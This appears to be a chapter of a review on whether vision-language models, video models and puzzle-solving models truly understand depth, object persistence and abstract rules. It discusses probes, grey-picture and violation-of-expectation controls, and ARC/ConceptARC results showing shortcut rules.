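A model's activations may contain information about a scene's layout that its answers don't show. Zou and Marttinen trained a probe to read depth from the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, using scenes in which neither size nor height predicted depth, so the probe could not have learned to rely on either cue alone. On photographs where height was misleading, the probe was right 82.6% of the time. This fell to 40.3% when they replaced each photograph with a grey image and kept the question and the objects' positions the same, so the probe must have been using something in the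 photograph itself.

Strengthening the depth signal made the model more accurate, while the same kind of change in random directions had almost no effect. Telling the model in the prompt not to rely on the cues made it slightly less accurate. Strengthening the signal helped less on photographs. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 75.0% to 80.6% on those where height was a misleading cue, but lowered the accuracy of both Gemma models tested.

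*When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) also locates the problem inside the language model. Depth information entered Qwen3-VL's language model nearly intact, but the error of a linear probe for depth was about twelve times larger at the last layer than at the first. When the researchers wrote depth information directly into the first layer, accuracy improved most on the pairs where height was misleading.

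These findings favour the view that the models have depth information and fail to use it, but a probe can make a network look more capable than it is. Dan trained a probe on Qwen3-VL-4B to read each object's position on the ground, and it explained 93% of the variation in depth. The same kind of probe explained 87% when it worked from exact pixel measurements instead of the network. The probe, which was trained on the true layouts, could therefore have done most of the conversion from picture to layout itself. The result shows that the information in the picture reaches the language model, but not that the model has worked out where the objects are on the ground.

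### The grey-picture test

Liao, Shen and colleagues give a sharper warning about both probes and interventions in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026). They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B two-option questions about where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view, then repeated the questions with a plain grey rectangle instead of the picture. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy in both cases, and that of a probe on its activations with the real picture.

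| Direction | Real picture | Grey picture | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82 | 49 | 85 |
| Above or below | 59 | 60 | 94 |
| In front or behind | 31 | 45 | 77 |

The probe did very well on "above or below", and an intervention that amplified the signal raised the model's accuracy by 21 points. The same intervention raised accuracy by 19 points when the picture was grey, so almost none of the improvement came from hidden knowledge of what was in the picture. Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe and the intervention had both picked up the model's habit of answering "above". A probe could not identify the correct answer from that habit alone, so the wording of the questions presumably helped as well. The names of the objects might be enough, since lamps are usually above rugs.

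For "in front or behind", the model did worse with the picture than without it, so it was using something in the picture but drawing the opposite conclusion. The same model correctly judged which object was closer to the camera on another benchmark, so it doesn't lack depth perception altogether. Liao and colleagues suspect that it learned a different convention for what counts as the front. They found broadly the same pattern in 13 of 14 models. The exception was a small model close to chance on everything.

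*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) qualifies the result for "above or below". The researchers mirrored the codes that mark where each patch of the picture belongs, without changing the patches. In two of three models, most left–right answers followed the codes. Many up–down answers did not, and some seemed to follow neither the codes nor the content. But 20% to 53% of that last group changed when the researchers turned the picture itself upside down, so habit can't account for all of them.

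### How many questions need the picture?

Withholding the picture tests an even simpler explanation, that models answer from the question alone. This test cannot show whether a model judges relations from the scene or from the flat picture, because a model that compares pixel widths also needs the picture.

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six general and medical benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described the missing images in detail. When told there was no image and asked to guess, they did worse, so tests that ask models to guess can underestimate the problem. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models and the radiologists, who had the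 X-rays.

The 70% to 80% includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that normally scores 80% would keep nearly a third of its accuracy by guessing at random. Luck matters even more in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which reports that for 46% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The benchmark also contains open questions, which are much harder to guess, but we still can't infer much about any single model from the 46%.

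How much models need the image to answer spatial questions depends on the benchmark. In *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which asks about long videos, GPT-5.4 scored 37.1% from the text alone, not far above the 31.3% for guessing. The best model with the video scored 59.2%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that a model without the image passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. But *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice test of volume, because the layout of the options revealed the answers. On other tasks in the same study, models lost up to 60 points without the images.

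Removing only part of a picture is a much weaker test than removing all of it. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model answered 94% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the full picture, 88% with part of it blacked out, and 50% with no picture, when it answered "no" every time.

CueClash passes this check. No model did better than chance without the picture or any description of the scene, so the wording of the statements can't explain the gaps that Dan measured.

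## Video models: do they expect objects to persist?

When a ball rolls behind a sofa, people expect it to still exist. Some researchers claim that networks trained to predict video learn basic physical expectations like this one. One lower-level explanation is that these networks react to unusual pixels or motion. Another is that they copy the training clip that looks most similar. Psychologists had similar doubts about babies, who can't say what they expect, and AI researchers have borrowed the psychologists' test.

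### Measuring surprise

In a *violation-of-expectation* test, a baby watches two nearly identical scenes, but in one something impossible happens. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and vanish. If babies look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign that the babies expected the ball to persist.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave a version of this test to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. During training, a program hides parts of each video. An encoder network turns the video into lists of numbers, and a predictor network estimates the numbers for the hidden parts rather than their pixels. The two networks learn together, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict.

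For the test, V-JEPA receives a few frames and predicts the numbers for the frames that follow. The researchers compare these with the numbers the encoder produces from the actual frames:

surprise at time *t* = sum of |predicted − actual|

Suppose three numbers described each moment, and V-JEPA predicted (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) for the moment when the ball should reappear. If the ball reappears, the encoder might give (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), for a surprise of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If it doesn't, the encoder might give (0.1, 0.2, 0.5), for a surprise of 0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.9. Averaging the surprise over the clip gives one score for each version.

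| | Ball rolls in | Ball hidden | Ball due to reappear | Afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible clip | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Impossible clip | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The impossible clip has the higher average, so this pair counts as correct. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of correct pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

The real differences are much smaller. In clips about hidden objects, the impossible version scored about 0.008 higher on average, with typical scores around 0.57. Scores for different possible clips varied by about twice that difference because some scenes are harder to predict. Without matched pairs, this variation could easily hide the effect of the impossible event.

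### Which explanations the pairs rule out

Both clips in a pair show the same objects against the same background, so an odd colour or a cluttered scene cannot explain the difference in surprise. Motion still could, because the ball is moving when it reappears in the possible clip, and a network that predicted all movement badly would have a larger error on that clip.

The IntPhys benchmark, one of the three that Garrido and colleagues used, deals with this by including four versions of each scene. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the successor benchmark, in which a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in it.

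| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes direction |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | impossible | possible |
| No brick | possible | impossible |

A network whose error rises whenever a ball changes direction would get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, so its accuracy would be 50%. To do better, the network has to combine information about the ball's movement with information about what is in the ball's way.

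Garrido and colleagues also ran the test on 20 untrained networks with random weights. These scored about 51% on IntPhys, but between 54% and 58% on most properties in another benchmark, GRASP, whose designers did not intend its videos to be compared in pairs. Some GRASP pairs evidently have low-level differences that reveal the answer, so a GRASP score is weak evidence of a high-level ability unless it is clearly higher than the untrained networks' scores.

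These controls do not exclude imitation of similar training clips. To test for that, researchers need to know exactly what the training clips contained.

### What V-JEPA got right

The largest V-JEPA model learned from about two million videos, including clips of activities such as kayaking and some 15 years' worth of tutorials. It had no training on the benchmarks. Its pairwise accuracy was 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. A smaller version, trained on the tutorials alone, gave these results by property:

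| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden objects still exist | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Objects don't jump between places | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
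| Objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

On GRASP, V-JEPA did not clearly beat the untrained networks at detecting objects that changed colour, passed through each other or stayed still when hit. It also failed on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab, but that test was hardly fair because V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. The InfLevel-lab clips depend on an earlier video showing, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. This memory limit does not obviously explain the failures on GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the model's frame rate. The evidence therefore supports the claim that V-JEPA has some expectations about single objects, but not the broader claim that it understands intuitive physics.

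VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but researchers tested them differently, by asking them in words which video was impossible. Gemini declined to choose 10–15% of the time, and researchers counted these cases as errors. The two models might have done better on a measure that did not require a verbal answer. Both are also old now.

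### Harder scenes, and surprise in the wrong place

The 98% did not carry over to more realistic scenes. IntPhys 2 keeps the four-version design but adds detailed backgrounds and moving cameras, and it hides objects for longer. The table shows each model's best accuracy.

| | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 |
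| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

Limited memory may account for part of the drop, because the model must keep track of a hidden object for longer. Even if it does, V-JEPA's expectation that objects persist holds only briefly and in simple scenes. Cosmos-4B's score of 85.4% also casts some doubt on the view that V-JEPA succeeds because it learns what to predict and what to ignore, because Cosmos-4B predicts a compressed version of the video produced by a network trained only to reconstruct it.

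A model may also get the right answer from the wrong part of the video. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the model's surprise in that region with its surprise over the whole clip. They tested an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children. Of 150 pairs, it got 47 right by both measures, 24 only in the marked region and 19 only over the whole clip. In those 19 cases, the correct overall score depended on errors elsewhere in the picture.

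This model was below chance by either measure, so we can't learn much about better models from its mistakes. Comparing finished models is more useful. On pairs that test whether objects move continuously, a model trained on video from three children fell from about 80% to 54% when only the marked region counted. A large V-JEPA trained on the same videos as the one that scored 98% rose from about 68% to 73%. This V-JEPA's success on these pairs, at least, does not seem to come from irrelevant parts of the scene.

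### Learning a law or copying a case

Video generators have to produce future frames as well as react to them. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether generators produce these frames by applying a physical law or by imitating the closest training clip. They trained small generators from scratch on simple animations, so they knew every clip the generators had seen.

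In one experiment, a ball moved at constant speed. The generator received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and continued the video. For ball speeds and sizes within the training range, the average error in speed was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from the measuring method. Outside that range it was 0.427, and neither larger generators nor a hundred times more training data reliably reduced it.

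The errors resembled the training clips. When Kang and colleagues left medium speeds out of training, a medium-speed ball tended to become fast or slow. When they trained a generator on fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction partway. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares could draw a ball well, but it turned a blue ball into a blue square. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases of this kind.

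The generators did more than copy whole clips, though. They handled most missing speeds correctly when the gap in the training speeds was small, and they could combine events they had seen separately. In a more complicated simulation with falling and colliding objects, people judged 67% of videos of new combinations physically wrong when training covered 6 combinations, but only 10% when it covered 60. The generators seem to have learned reusable pieces of behaviour that work near the training examples and fail further away.

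### Realistic videos with the wrong outcome

Commercial generators train on far more varied video. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 396 real videos of events such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the middle. Each model continued a video for five seconds from its opening frame or frames. The score measures how closely the continuation matches the real video in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. The researchers filmed every event twice, and a score of 100 means the continuation matches the real video as closely as the two recordings match each other.

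The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. Gemini 1.5 Pro could pick out Sora's video from a real one only 55.6% of the time. Sora's low score is partly due to its frequent cuts to another shot, which the scoring penalises heavily, and so understates its physical accuracy. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but eight models are too few to rule one out. Individual cases still show that a video can look real and be physically wrong. In a video from a model other than Sora, a burning match touched water, and a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire from the match.

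Those models are all from 2024 or earlier. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 11 newer ones, using a test that does not depend on matching pixels. The test uses 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box just far enough onto a table to stay there and a box just too far over the edge. A generator solves a pair only if it shows the right outcome for both pictures, so random guessing would score 25%.

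The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3%. On the simulated pairs, no model solved more than 5.3%. Scores fell below chance because the models usually showed the same outcome for both pictures in a pair, which guarantees one mistake. When the outcomes did differ, the small change in the picture did not decide them, because the models switched outcomes about as often when Luo and colleagues moved an object the same distance without crossing the tipping point.

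Kang and colleagues had suggested that pictures may simply not show such fine differences clearly enough. That excuse fails here, because Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model, answered most of the same questions correctly from the pictures. These are the scores on the 150 realistic pairs:

| | Pairs solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Best video generator | 31.3 |
| The same generator, told the outcome in the prompt | 86.7 |
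| Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words | 87.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring the picture with code | 93.3 |

The generator can therefore usually draw the right outcome but cannot infer it from the picture. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the concern that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described it falling. The generator's improvement also supports this concern.

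Other 2026 results also suggest that video generators have trouble keeping track of a scene. In *Apple-π* (2026), generators do better with one physical law at a time than with events in which the result of one law sets the starting conditions for another. Luo and colleagues also saw objects duplicate or change shape, most often in two of the weaker models. So some current generators still fail even at object persistence.

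### Passing the surprise test but failing to generate

A generator's activations may still distinguish possible events from impossible ones. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards on real and simulated test clips, from each finished clip to the noise it could have come from. They trained linear probes on the activations recorded along the way to tell possible clips from impossible ones. The probes averaged 81.3% on the best generator, WAN-1.3B, and 71.4% on a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive did no better than chance, so the generators must have computed the information themselves.

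The probes were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmarks, so they could learn whatever distinguished the impossible clips. In that respect, this is an easier test than raw surprise. As with depth in Stable Diffusion, information that a probe can read does not necessarily determine what the model draws. A larger generator from the WAN family solved only 14.0% of the pairs in the Flip Test.

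The surprise test is also easier than generation. Suppose a model predicts whether the ball will reappear as a single number, where 1 means it does and 0 means it doesn't. If the model predicts 0.6, its error is 0.4 on the possible clip and 0.6 on the impossible one, so it gets the pair right. It would get a perfect score by doing this on every pair. But a generator that drew the ball with a probability of 0.6 would make it vanish in 40% of its videos.

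A model that passes the surprise test therefore expects the right outcome more than the wrong one in scenes like those in the test. That expectation may be weak, and the model may lack a record of the scene precise enough to work out what happens next. Poor drawing can't explain most of a generator's failures, since the best generator draws the right outcome in most cases when given a description of it.

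V-JEPA has not been tested on the second half of this comparison because it cannot turn its predictions into pictures. Its low score on IntPhys 2 is a better reason than the generators' behavior to doubt that its expectations are broad.

### Does practice with blocks help?

Motamed and colleagues raise the possibility that training a model only on videos is not enough for it to learn what causes what. A child can push a tower and see what happens, but such a model has to separate causes from coincidences without being able to experiment.

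Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this with pictures of simulated block towers. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on four tasks. In one, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In the others, it estimated how far to move a misplaced block, either on top of the tower or on the ground beside it. Some copies learned by trial and error, with rewards that depended on the results of their answers, and others learned from examples of correct answers.

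Both methods worked on the task the model had practised. In judging stability, the model scored 0.943 out of 1 when trained by trial and error and 0.969 when trained on examples. In moving the top block sideways, it earned nearly the maximum reward of 20 with either method.

Very little of this carried over. Models that had learned to move the top block well scored about zero out of 20 when the block was on the ground, although they only had to move it farther sideways. On photographs of real wooden towers, models trained to judge stability with either method were right about 60% of the time, less often than people. However, an older model trained to move blocks later learned to judge stability faster than one without that training.

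Even before this training, probes could decode a tower's stability from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues take this to mean that the model has the competence but does not turn it into performance. But they also point out that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to determine whether one of these towers is stable. The probes may be picking up only those pixels, which would not show that the model understands why towers fall.

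The experiment is a weak test of the idea that children learn physics by handling things. In the main version, the model gave one answer, received a number as its reward and never saw the tower move. In another version, it saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing a third. It learned that task too, but could not then do it from a single picture.

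## Grid and letter puzzles: right answers for unintended reasons

Some puzzles show a few worked examples, and the solver has to find the rule behind them. When a model solves such puzzles, people often claim that it has grasped the concepts they were built on, such as *object*, *inside* or *same*. One lower-level explanation is that the model has found a pattern in how the puzzle is encoded. Another is that it recalls how similar puzzles in its training data were solved.

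### The ARC puzzles

The best-known puzzles of this kind are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one task, the rule is to cut out the part of the grid inside the largest rectangle.

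Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on ideas that are as close to innate as possible, which he took from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on core knowledge. They include the idea that the world consists of objects that persist and move continuously, a sense of small quantities and more and less, and basic geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment. Psychologists disagree about whether people are born with these ideas or learn them early.

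People see the grids in colour, but models usually receive text in which each colour is a digit. Black is 0 and red is 2, so a row of black, red, red, black becomes 0 2 2 0. The digits are meant to be arbitrary labels, but unlike colours they have an order and are odd or even, so a model can find patterns in the text that nobody put in the puzzle.

A 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85% on 100 hidden tasks, and the best entry reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a different set of 100 tasks at low effort and 88% at high effort. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to these tasks, have since risen just as steeply. At least two ordinary people had solved each of its tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but the best contest entry in 2025 scored 24%. Faisal (2026),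 in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25% in December 2026.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

These scores count correct grids, however they were produced. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute therefore asked models to state the rule too, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The study used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles from 2023. It has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and three test grids per task, for a total of 480 items. The models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all now well behind the best models. The human answers came from the original 2023 study, in which people saw the grids as pictures.

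The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. A rule could be the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted all the examples, or one that didn't fit them. In one task, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects and leave the rest. It drew these answers:

| Solver | Stated rule, in short | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | intended |
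| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | fits, but unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | does not fit |

Gemini's rule depends on the colour numbers, which a person looking at the picture could not have used. Other unintended rules relied on features of the grid itself. In a task about which shape lies at the bottom of an overlapping stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This worked on the examples because covered shapes tend to have cells missing, but it would fail if the bottom shape were barely covered.

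The next table gives results for text input, with medium reasoning effort and the option to run Python code. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule (%) | Fits, but unintended (%) | Does not fit (%) | Unclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
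| People (pictures) | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

The usual summary is that models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids and people for about 90%. The human figure excludes correct grids for which the person's rule was missing or too vague to classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since most of the clear rules were the intended ones, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

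The grids that o3 got wrong are better evidence that the unintended rules matter. The published percentages imply that o3 stated an intended rule about 275 times and got about 264 of those grids right, or 96%. About 137 times, it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples, and it got only about 76 of those grids right, or 55%. The unintended rules often failed on the next grid, so they were not just odd wordings of the intended ones.

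It is less clear whether they show a lack of abstraction. Two or three examples usually fit many rules, and the designers counted on solvers to choose the one that seems simplest to a person. A model that favors different rules could be good at finding general rules and still pick an unintended one. Some of the unintended rules are also fairly abstract. In a task about containment, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. That is close to a definition of being outside, although it would not erase the middle cell of a solid three-by-three block.

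Beger and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people would also use numerical shortcuts if they had to solve the puzzles as arrays of digits. That possibility weakens the comparison between people and models, but it doesn't answer the researchers' objection to inferring from a high score on the digit version that a model grasps the intended concepts.

### The same puzzles as pictures

When the models received pictures instead of digits, their accuracy fell sharply. In 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* had already reported that a version of GPT-4 that could take images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version, and treated this as further evidence that models were far behind people in abstract reasoning.

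The stated rules make that conclusion doubtful for the newer models. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid:

| Picture input | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule, all items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

When the input was an image instead of text, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but it found the intended rule only about 17 points less often. The researchers found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or slightly misplaced objects, in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. When o3 couldn't use Python to analyse the image, its accuracy was only 5.6%. Poor vision was therefore an auxiliary factor that hid some of the ability to find the rule. It can't account for every failure, since o3 still missed the intended rule on 60% of the items, though misread examples may have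 caused some of those misses too.

Formatting was a more trivial auxiliary factor in the text version. Claude sometimes put brackets or commas in its grid, which the instructions did not allow. Accepting these answers raised its accuracy without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost the human score.

### Does a stated rule reveal the rule used?

All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. A model could produce a grid by one process and then describe another, and researchers have found that models' explanations of their arithmetic don't always match the mechanism inside. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, and it did in 92% to 98% of cases with text input and 94% to 97% with pictures.

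This check is weak when the grid is correct. If the intended rule and an unintended one both lead to the right grid, a match can't show which one the model used. The check is much stronger when the grid is wrong. Suppose a model says it removes the two smallest shapes, and does so when it should have removed the top and bottom ones. The stated rule explains that mistake, unlike the intended rule. About half of o3's wrong grids with text input came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples, so the high rate of agreement supports treating o3's stated rules as a rough guide.

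But the models' stated rules often varied between runs, so they don't reveal a fixed strategy. When the researchers ran 48 of the items three times, each model's rule got the same verdict in all three runs only about 55% of the time. A model that stated an unintended rule once may well have found the intended one on another try.

More test grids per task would help, because a rule that works by luck on one grid will probably fail on another. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates such tasks and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. Either a shortcut that works on some grids or the right rule applied carelessly would produce this pattern, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

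The tasks are hard partly because many different rules fit the same three examples. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small network from scratch on the examples, and it solved all ten grids in 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples per task instead of three, it solved all ten in 58%.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at Qwen3.5-27B's activations after it had read the examples. They compared each task with two others, one with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one with a different operation. In the middle layers, the task with the same operation had the more similar activations 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they compared tasks by shared concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. Restricting the comparison to tasks that looked alike hardly changed the result for operations. The model therefore seems to group puzzles more by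 what happens to the objects than by the benchmark's concepts. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

### Letters in a different order

An earlier dispute turned on puzzles made of letters. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including this one:

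[a b c] → [a b e]

[m n o] → ?

Only the last letter changes in the example, moving two places forward in the alphabet from c to e. Moving o two places forward gives q, so the answer is [m n q].

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that such scores depended on familiar material. They gave people and GPT models similar problems using made-up alphabets, which had some letters in a different order or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

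Suppose the prompt gives an alphabet in which q and w have changed places:

a b c d e f g h i j k l m n o p w r s t u v q x y z

The example still moves the last letter two places on, because c, d and e are where they always were. But two places on from o is now w, and the answer is [m n w]. This makes the item a cue conflict, and it even separates several ways of going wrong:

| Answer | Process that would produce it |
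|---|---|
| m n w | moves two places on in the new alphabet |
| m n q | moves two places on in the ordinary alphabet |
| m n e | copies the last letter from the example |
| m n p or m n r | uses the new alphabet but miscounts by one |

Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the altered problems require the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. On this view, the models could identify the analogy but not carry it out. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. People also have to count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet as they do. The altered problems may therefore be hardly any harder for them, despite placing a heavy extra demand on a model.

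The reply also limits what the original results can show. If a model can find the letter two places after o only because it has seen "o, p, q" so often, its success on the original items depended partly on memory. Those items could still show that it noticed the relation between c and e, but not that it could apply the relation to any ordered series.

An experimenter could decide between the two explanations by testing counting separately, giving a model the new alphabet and asking which letter comes two places after o. Suppose the model solves 90% of the ordinary analogies and answers 70% of these counting questions correctly. If counting were the only new obstacle, and counting failures were independent of failures on the ordinary analogies, the model should solve about 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the altered analogies. A score near 60% would support Webb and colleagues' explanation, while a score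 of 20% would mean that something else was wrong as well.

The experimenter could also remove the obstacle by letting the model use a program that looks up positions, and see whether its accuracy recovers. The program must not solve the rest of the problem. It may report which letter comes two places after o, but the model has to work out for itself that it needs the letter two places on. The model's mistakes can also help show what went wrong. A model that keeps answering [m n q] is following the ordinary alphabet, while poor counting in the new one would be more likely to produce [m n p] or [m n r].

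### When an alteration changes the task

Psychologists who study babies have had the same argument, which Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and almost all of them then reached for the helper. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original study's first author replied that the new scenes had made it hard to see what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

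Altering a puzzle can show that a network's success depended on something that shouldn't matter, such as a bounce or the usual order of the alphabet. A lower score on the altered version is evidence against the general ability only if that version is no harder for other reasons. Equal human scores on both versions are a useful check, but they show only that the change doesn't make the puzzle harder for people.

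Replacing ARC's digits with symbols is a cleaner change than reordering the alphabet, because it needs no counting. Beger and colleagues wrote "!" for 0, "?" for 1 and so on, which leaves all shapes and colour matches intact. They tested GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the letter dispute, twice on each set of public tasks.

| GPT-5.2 | Digits (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2 | 63.2 |
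| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8 | 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5 | 13.5 |

Beger and colleagues call the test preliminary and attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks in the usual format. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with symbols, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits. The 14-point drop could come from numerical shortcuts or from the software splitting rows of punctuation into awkward pieces. Changing which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations, because the text would keep its familiar form. A model that treats the digits only as labels should give the same grid under every shuffle, apart from the relabelling.

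New puzzles can test whether models are recalling old ones, but a lower score on them can also have more than one explanation. The models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new tasks. Some of the models may have trained on the old tasks. But the new tasks may also be harder, since the counting tasks, for example, require a more complicated drawing, so the gap doesn't measure how much the models had memorised.

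The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games with no instructions. Scores on it have depended more on the test conditions than on any change to the items. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without.

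People who play these games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the version that preserves reasoning is the fairer comparison with them. The lower score mostly reflects an auxiliary factor. Blind trial and error is unlikely to explain the higher score, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed it writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and using them to plan its moves. These games give feedback after every move, so play is likely to expose a mistaken rule, whereas a ConceptARC task has only three test grids on which an unintended rule can fail.

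## Othello and Manhattan: does a network trained on moves learn the board or the map?

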